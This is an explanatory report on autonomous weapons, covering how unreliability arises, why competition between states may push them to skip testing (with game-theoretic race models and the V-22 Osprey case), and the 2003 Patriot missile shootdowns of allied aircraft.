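# Autonomous weapons and the risk of fielding unreliable systems under military competition

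## What autonomous weapons are and what it means for one to be unreliable

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A person still decides to switch it on, and normally decides where and for how long it will search. After that, its sensors and software determine what it hits and when. Armed forces want such weapons mainly because they react quickly and can operate without a radio link. They can respond to a salvo of incoming missiles faster than a crew can, and can keep working where jamming has cut the link that a remotely piloted drone needs.

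The idea of autonomous weapons predates the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a person supervising, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC also says that limits on where the weapons may operate and what they may attack are loosening. A targeting error that would do little harm over open sea can kill many people over a town.

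States have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Much of the debate therefore borrows American terms from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) (the Directive). In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*). No revised text had been made public by early December, so this report uses the 2023 wording.

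### Four kinds of system

The Israeli Harpy is the usual early example of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, then dives into its target and explodes. The Harpy homes in on enemy radars by following their signals. Whoever launches it chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026), Noah Tan dates this ability to the early 1990s and says the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition.

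A supervised autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator watches it and can stop it. The US Navy has had one since 1980, a Gatling gun called the Phalanx that protects ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the Directive, explains in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a sailor normally controls the gun directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the sailor switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than any human could.

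Most guided missiles are semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A fighter pilot firing an AIM-120 air-to-air missile chooses the target aircraft, and the missile's own seeker guides it through the last stretch. The Directive relies on crews to launch such "fire and forget" missiles so that, as far as possible, only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If something else is in view, the missile may well hit that instead.

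A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for people to decide on, so it is not itself an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence into a shared picture and helps staff with targeting. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software commanding whole groups of drones will soon be able to choose targets and order strikes without an operator, and that it should then count as an autonomous weapon. That seems correct under the Directive, because its definition depends on who selects the target, not on whether the system selecting it is itself a drone.

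### Why "human in the loop" is a poor dividing line

Public debate usually classifies these weapons by a person's place in a decision "loop," a scheme that is easy to remember but describes the human role badly. The Congressional Research Service describes a semi-autonomous weapon as having a human "in the loop," a supervised autonomous weapon as having a human "on the loop," and an autonomous weapon as having a human "out of the loop."

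Horowitz imagines a successor to the AIM-120 missile whose seeker uses image recognition to find a target after launch, in an area without communications. With either missile, a commander authorises the use of force and a pilot fires. Yet the AIM-120 is classed as "in the loop" and its successor as "out of the loop", because the successor's seeker selects the target. Horowitz would drop the "loop" terminology altogether because he thinks it suggests continuous human oversight during an attack, which even ordinary missiles do not have.

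The label can also change while the hardware stays the same. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop". But according to Tan, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still approve each attack, which would put the operator "in the loop". A change of orders could presumably remove that requirement.

Officials do not use "in the loop" consistently either. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) said that under the Directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The Directive never uses that phrase, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026) describes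 a revised US targeting doctrine in which "in the loop" means, more narrowly, that a human initiates the action. The doctrine also describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. Other countries use different terms. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "meaningful human control" for a group of 42 states.

The phrase also leaves out how good the human decision is. An operator may approve whatever the software proposes when there are only a few seconds to decide and the screen makes the proposal look certain, a tendency called automation bias. Even careful operators can act on bad data. Early in the Iran war of 2026, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, and NOTUS reports that outdated data had apparently labelled the building as a military facility.

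Asking who selects the target works better, though the answer is also unclear in some cases. Under the Directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group that an operator can select, but a model of tank does not. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

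### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system does what its makers intended under stated conditions. Predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do in the situation at hand. The ICRC draws this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), tying reliability to the likelihood of failure, and predictability to how a weapon functions and the consequences of its use.

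Suppose an attack drone is fairly reliable and hits the right target 98 times in 100. If its failures occur at random, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attacks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18 percent for ten attacks and 87 percent for a hundred. The operator can be fairly sure that a long campaign will include a failure, but may be unable to predict which attack will go wrong.

Now suppose the drone has the same average failure rate but fails only in fog. An operator who knows this can keep it on the ground in fog and lose very little. In a foggy month the drone would be very unreliable but also quite predictable, and for many purposes it is a better weapon than one that fails unpredictably.

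The average also leaves out what happened in the two bad attacks. A drone that drops into an empty field has failed, but one that hits a bus has carried out an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the commander did not mean to attack. Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Software that attacks only when the match is nearly certain will hit fewer buses but miss more tanks. A weapon that never fired would avoid unintended engagements but be useless, so the Directive explicitly accepts some of this risk. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission.

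The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes older weapons like the Harpy as predictable, because their tracking functions are simple. Both can be right, because a Harpy's operator knows that it will fly at a transmitting radar, but not which radar that will be or who will be standing next to it. With modern image recognition, even how the weapon will function is hard to predict, because engineers can only partly reconstruct why a model produced a particular output.

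Official American definitions cover only part of this. The White House memorandum defines reliability, robustness (keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones) and controllability (the ability to monitor and correct a system), but not predictability. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) argues that military AI should also do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. Lawyers have to decide whether people must be able to understand the reasons. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain how the system reaches its outcomes.

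### Where failures come from

Some failures start in the weapon itself. Hardware breaks, as when a fin jams or a battery dies in the cold. Software contains coding errors, and even a program that runs as written can fail in a situation its programmers did not anticipate. Perception fails when the sensors and recognition software misread a scene. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. It is hard to notice from outside because the software can still return a label in the desert.

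Other failures arise from a weapon's interactions with its operators, enemies and other machines. When control passes between person and machine, the operator may not realise which mode the weapon is in, or may get control back too late to do anything useful. Enemies jam radios, send false signals, set out decoys and break into software or its supply chain. Two systems that each behave properly alone can also interact in ways that neither design team intended. Testers call this emergent behaviour, and the Directive requires them to look for it.

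### One fault, many weapons

When a thousand drones run identical software, conditions that cause one to make a mistake are likely to cause the rest to make it too. A thousand soldiers who each make a mistake in 2 percent of engagements will do so at different moments and for different reasons, such as fatigue or a misheard order.

Independent failures and failures with a shared cause can have the same average rate. Suppose 1,000 drones each make one attack a day, and 2 percent of attacks fail in the long run. If the errors are independent, about 20 attacks will fail each day, and the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30. If a single software fault causes every failure, and the conditions that trigger it (such as a new camouflage pattern) occur on 2 days in 100, all 1,000 attacks will fail on each of those two days and none will fail on the other 98. An enemy who discovers the trigger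 can also choose when to create those conditions.

Real forces fall somewhere between these extremes. Drones see a target from different angles, and a wrong map can mislead an entire brigade of humans. One correction can also repair every copy of shared software. Before certain autonomous weapons can be approved, the Directive requires tests to have shown that engineers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But each update also spreads any new fault it contains to the whole fleet.

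### What test and evaluation consists of

Test and evaluation means the trials and analysis that show whether a weapon works and is safe, before and after an armed force fields it. Engineers verify that the hardware and software meet their specification and validate that the weapon suits its purpose. Developmental tests are meant to find faults while the design can still change. In operational tests, military users operate the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts. The Directive requires all of this for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as well as tests of their resistance to cyberattack. Senior officials must also separately review some autonomous weapons. After fielding, testers are supposed to keep collecting data, test again when the software changes, and watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new trials.

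Work after fielding is easy to neglect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, only some of them weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300, some at an early stage, are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department.

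Testing is also slow because measuring a low failure rate takes many trials, which better management cannot change. If a weapon fails twice in 100 trials, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Simulation can provide that many trials at low cost, but the results are useful only if the simulated battlefield resembles the real one.

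Testing cannot go on forever, and Horowitz notes that some accidents are inevitable with any weapon. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service cites, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a given weapon, delaying it leaves a worse one in use. How much testing is enough is therefore a judgement about risk, and a government that fears a rival is about to overtake it may settle for less.

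## The argument that rivalry leads states to field weapons before they are tested

Fear of a rival can push a government to field a weapon early even when both governments would rather wait. The argument starts from the security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) made a standard idea in international relations. No higher authority enforces states' promises, so each state has to consider what happens if it holds back and the other does not. Many of the steps a state takes to become safer also make other states less safe, whether or not it intends this. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts.

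Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It argued that Britain would be much worse off if Russia alone built one, whereas if both built, Britain would waste a good deal of money but be no weaker. The memorandum therefore favoured building, and did not mention the possibility that neither side might build.

### From the security dilemma to skipped tests

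Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, applied this reasoning to military AI. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) describes two kinds of race that can occur separately.

In a race for speed in battle, each side automates more of its decisions to react faster than the other, until people can no longer follow what their own forces are doing. Scharre compares this to the flash crashes that automated trading has caused in financial markets. Such a race could occur even if the weapons were thoroughly tested.

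Armed forces racing to field weapons take shortcuts in testing and end up with accident-prone systems. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom on safety". It can happen even with slow weapons. For example, a navy could rush a slow underwater drone into service because it expects a rival to have one next year.

The argument about fielding runs roughly as follows:

1. Two rival states each think that autonomous weapons may give the other an important advantage.
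2. Neither can see how far the other has got.
3. Testing takes time, so a state that tests fully may field its weapons later.
4. Each state expects to lose more by being late than by fielding a weapon that might fail.
5. Both cut their testing short, so both have less reliable weapons and neither has a lead.

The second step is more plausible for AI-enabled weapons than for tanks or ships. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023), an article on the ethics of preparing for war, points out that a weapon's use of AI depends on its software, which an outside observer cannot see. Estimates of a rival's abilities also go out of date quickly. A rival's test programme is presumably even harder to observe, since a photograph of a drone does not show how many trials its software has been through.

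The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how large the advantage is and how bad the accidents are.

### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between testing a new weapon fully and fielding it early. Being ahead is worth 10 to a state, being behind is worth −10, and parity is worth 0. Early fielding carries a 30 percent chance of an accident, which would mean a loss of 20 for the state, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6. These numbers are invented to show what the argument depends on.

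| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: 4 |
| **A fields early** | A: 4, B: −10 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by fielding early and 0 by testing. If B fields early, A gets −6 by doing the same and −10 by testing. Early fielding is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both field early and get −6, although both would have got 0 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

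The result reverses if the expected loss from an accident, *c*, is high enough. Fielding early yields 10 − *c* instead of 0 if the rival tests, and −*c* instead of −10 if the rival does not. Whatever the rival does, fielding early is better if *c* is below 10 and testing is better if it is above 10. With a 30 percent chance of an accident, *c* exceeds 10 only if the accident causes a loss of more than about 33.

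The advantage of fielding early may also be smaller than it looks, because an unreliable weapon is less useful. Suppose that unreliability halves the stakes, so that being ahead is worth 5 and being behind −5. A state that fields early then gets −1 instead of 0 if its rival tests, and −6 instead of −5 if its rival also fields early. Testing is better in both cases, even though the expected loss from an accident is still 6.

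That last result holds only if each state believes that the other's untested weapon is as flawed as its own. But a general hears about his own drone's failures from his engineers, and may have seen the rival's drone only in a parade. If he values his own early weapon at 5 but fears losing 10 to the rival's, he should test if the rival tests and field early if the rival fields early. Jervis compares this situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts, but each will run after a rabbit if he expects the others to. With these numbers, a state should field early if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to do so.

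Repeated rounds also give states a reason to keep testing. A state that breaks a pattern of mutual testing gains 4 once, but if its rival responds in kind, it then gets −6 instead of 0 in every later round. This deters only a state that expects its rival to find out.

The loss of 20 also includes only the harm that the fielding government counts. If a weapon fails and harms civilians in a third country, the government may count much less than the full harm and accept a risk it would not take at home.

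### What formal models add

The worked example treats safety as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which each competitor chooses how much safety to give up. The model describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but it has become a common starting point for work on dangerous technology races.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with *e* = 1 considers it no better than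 a disaster.

When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stays at full safety if that is above 1. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, rising to 80 percent with five.

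Information about capabilities changes the risk as well. For two teams with μ at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In the model, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know both capabilities or only their own varies. If μ is 2, so that capability matters more, bitter enemies face a 42 percent risk when they know both capabilities and 33 percent when each knows only its own.

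This result, which seems to count against the openness often recommended between rivals, depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states competing for a military technology, and added luck. In their version, it is safer for the states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and this usually outweighs the added danger when they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that risk rises when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. That is closer to the case of autonomous weapons, which both sides are likely to field.

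Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving that they had them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and it concerns how fast the United States built missiles more than how well it tested them.

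Other models address which competitor takes the risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the most dangerous competitor may be a capable runner-up. A state that is behind cuts corners on safety if it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance of winning, and otherwise waits.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team chooses once, so no team can observe a rival and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI firms that choose over time when to stop. If the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if the others did, but when firms can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a contest over who gives up first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the harm from a disaster separately from the harm of losing, so a government can regard an uncontrolled AI as worse than a rival's victory. In the worked example, this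 corresponds to raising the accident cost without changing the stakes of the race.

These models fit autonomous weapons only loosely. Most of them have a single prize and a disaster that harms everyone. A new attack drone gives its owner an advantage that may last until the rival copies it, and if it misidentifies a truck, the victims are the people nearby. The models' percentages therefore do not apply to these weapons, although the idea that hostility and a close contest make states less careful probably does. Even then, a model can only show that the idea follows from the model's assumptions.

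There is little evidence on how people actually behave when they compete. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, or that attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

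In further analyses they had not planned, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Because every player had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much rivalry increased risk-taking. The results do suggest that people respond to what a competitor has just done, and the stag hunt version of the argument depends on this.

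### The Osprey precedent

Scharre's main example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, a crewed aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Any helicopter that descends quickly at low forward speed can sink into its own disturbed air and lose lift, a condition pilots call vortex ring state. The Osprey has a rotor on each side, and if only one loses lift, the aircraft can roll over and dive.

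In April 2000 an Osprey crashed during an exercise in Arizona and killed all 19 Marines aboard, according to Nextgov's *DOD audit* (2000). The cause was vortex ring state. *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the original plan had 103 test conditions for the aircraft's flying qualities, including those meant to investigate vortex ring state. Managers cut the number to 49 to save money and time, and crews flew only 33. The 16 they left out were at high weight and at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots. Scharre describes all 103 as tests of vortex ring state, which is slightly too narrow.

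Officials defending the programme told Lewis (2001), a reporter for *Flight International*, that the original plan had covered every contingency and that they had changed it based on the data they collected. Investigators attributed the crash to pilot error and a descent far faster than the flight manual's limit of 800 feet per minute.

The pilots exceeded the limit, but they may not have understood the danger of doing so. The Navy's operational testers, whom GAO quotes, concluded that the manual did not warn pilots strongly enough about fast descents because developmental testing of such descents was incomplete. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester added that planners had known the Osprey could enter vortex ring state but had not expected the aircraft to behave as it did afterwards. More testing might well have revealed this behavior, though nobody can be sure it would have prevented the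 crash.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the managers were racing a foreign rival. GAO blames cost and schedule, and Scharre quotes the programme manager as saying that a funding deadline mattered more than complete testing. GAO also explains that managers in many programmes put off difficult tests because a failed test makes a programme look less attractive and exposes it to budget cuts.

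The Osprey therefore supports only part of the argument. It shows that an armed force can skip important tests under ordinary peacetime pressure, and a rival could plausibly add to that pressure. But when an autonomous weapon reaches troops without enough testing, the cause may be a budget deadline, even if officials cite competition with China.

### Whether there is an arms race

Scharre warns of a race to the bottom on safety but denies that there is an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent.

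Scharre's evidence was an outside estimate that the Pentagon had about $5 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of its budget. That shows military AI was a small item at the time, but Wallace's test concerns growth, which one year's share does not measure.

US defence spending would grow by far more than Wallace's threshold of 10 percent a year if Congress granted the Trump administration's request of about $1.5 trillion for 2027. China's announced defence budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. Since the test requires abnormal growth on both sides, official figures still do not show an arms race between the two countries. However, China's real spending may differ from what it announces, and the American increase would count only if it resulted from the rivalry.

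Other researchers use the term "arms race" more loosely. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that the world could be "sleepwalking" into an arms race in autonomous weapons. Their concern is how the technology will develop, so they could be right even if Scharre was right about the budgets of 2020.

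The label "arms race" matters less for testing than it seems to, because skipping tests saves money and a state can therefore field a weapon too early without spending more. What leaders say may matter more. Scharre, like Regan and Davidovic, wants governments to stop announcing an AI arms race because the announcement gives rivals a reason to hurry. This is good advice if the states are in a stag hunt, where a speech could make a rival afraid enough to field early. It would achieve little in the original version of the worked example, where fielding early is better for a state whatever its rival does.

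### Armed forces want weapons that work

A commander whose drones crash or hit the wrong vehicles gains nothing from getting them early. Scharre accepts this and notes that armed forces often make equipment sturdier than its commercial equivalent, even when that makes it heavier or harder to use. If unreliability reduces a weapon's value enough, self-interest alone will lead a state to test it.

But armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most other employers would. Scharre counts more than 5,000 US service members who died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. Commanders regret such deaths but see some as part of preparing for war. They may think about a new drone's accidents the same way, at least if the victims are their own troops.

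They may also misjudge the risk. In the worked example, a state that believes the chance of an accident is 30 percent fields early. If the true chance is 60 percent, the expected loss is 12 and the state should have tested, but the tests it skipped were the best way to learn the true chance. Scharre adds that organisations can persuade themselves that a danger is smaller than it is, which others have given as an explanation for the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

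A weapons programme can waste years on paperwork and still rush the part that matters for safety. This weakens another version of the objection, which is that military bureaucracies are too slow to race anyone. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from initial concept to first operational deployment, but the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, then the department's top weapons buyer, later called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

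### Delay also costs lives

So far, the only drawback of testing in the worked example has been the risk of falling behind. But soldiers have to fight with older weapons during testing, and some may die as a result. Civilians may die too if the new weapon would have been more accurate than the one it replaces.

Let *d* be this loss from waiting, which a state bears whether or not it has a rival. A state without a rival should field early whenever *c*, the expected loss from an accident, is less than *d*. If *c* is 6 and *d* is 8, early fielding is the right decision, and two rivals that both field early are better off than if both had waited. With a rival, a state fields early whenever *c* is less than *d* + 10. Rivalry therefore leads to a worse choice only when *c* is between *d* and *d* + 10, where both states would do better to test but neither will.

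Critics who point to an accident and defenders of rapid fielding who point to a war both still need an estimate of *c* and *d* for the weapon in question to make their case. The harm from waiting is likely to be greatest in wartime, which is also when Scharre expects the pressure to cut corners to be worst. Whether a new weapon will save lives depends on how well it works, which the tests are supposed to measure.

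Sometimes an armed force does not have to choose between fielding an autonomous weapon early and testing it fully. Regan and Davidovic recommend fielding such weapons gradually, with only some functions switched on at first while testers continue to work on the riskier ones. A drone could begin by finding and tracking vehicles for an operator, and be allowed to attack them by itself only after it had passed further tests. Troops would get part of the benefit early, and the state would have less reason to skip the remaining tests.

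## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

When the Patriot air defence system entered service in 1984, it could fire automatically, but the US Army told crews not to use that mode. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews were using it regularly. During the invasion, Patriots destroyed eight Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably a ninth. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and a third allied aircraft fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

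The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so it did not make the machine-learning errors that occur in newer weapons. But its crews, like those of newer weapons, had a minute or less to decide whether to trust a computer's output.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station in a truck. The radar detects and tracks objects. The computer classifies each object by its flight path and other characteristics, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sends out a coded radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, or a friend with broken equipment.

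In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only after an operator authorises the launch, which makes it a semi-autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever the computer has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. In either mode, the launchers must be at "ready" rather than "standby" to fire.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space, but the Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode handled unusual or ambiguous situations too poorly to be used against aircraft.

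In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews needed the automatic mode because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each step. According to Hawley, the Army became overconfident after the war and began to rely on the automatic mode. He also criticises the mode for being nearly all or nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement. The crew's main task was to notice a mistaken launch in time to stop it.

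### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's operators checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, received none and fired.

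A British board of inquiry found several contributory causes, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A working encrypted reply would have prevented the attack. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

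The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery was working largely alone, not because it fired by itself. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) says the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, with a person approving the launch.

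The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the Tornado's faulty IFF than the British account did. It found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, because IFF equipment will sometimes fail, and a battery that treats a descending aircraft without a working transponder as a missile will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

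### The American F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, but nobody was hurt, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Its public summary says the battery was believed to be an enemy missile system, but does not say how the Patriot's computer had identified the F-16. The full report is classified, so it is unclear whether the battery was about to fire.

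Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, but their launchers went to standby.

On 2 April, this precaution failed. Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order to "bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten in the rush, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

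According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command's inquiry instead found that crews at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that each crew's report made the others more confident. The inquiry also said that the command centre had ordered the launch. Its public summary did not explain how operators could have confused a plane with a much faster missile.

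Hawley thinks electromagnetic interference created a false missile track where there was no object, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. *Machine Failing* describes how pulses from several Patriot radars could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles when the radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If this happened, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a real missile, because the same interference could have created false tracks on all of them.

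The evidence may never settle this, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs (2004) in *Blue On Blue*. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion and seen false missile tracks on its screens before the invasion. According to an internal Army report he cites, a battery in Jordan had the same trouble, but the information had not reached units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

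Riggs's unnamed sources say that another battery, about 100 miles to the south, was ordered to fire at the F/A-18 flying with White's, which had also appeared as a ballistic missile. This crew had more time, waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot White down saw fifteen supposed missiles at once and did not believe the screen. If these accounts are right, crews could catch the computer's mistakes when they had time or a recent reason to doubt it.

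An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, according to Hawley, who considered that unfair. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline. The Air Force, meanwhile, barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley notes that getting permission was often too slow for stopping ballistic missiles, but luckily no more came.

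### Nine missiles and two aircraft

The Defense Science Board found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes confirmed by other sensors and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board therefore called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but noted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

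Patriots made eleven engagements, two of them (18 percent) against friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent. *Machine Failing* gives a rate of 25 percent, or three in twelve, but this includes the F-16, which the Patriot never fired at.

The risk looks very different when measured per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. This rate is more relevant to a commander deciding whether to fly aircraft near Patriots at all, while the earlier figure is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to believe an alarm.

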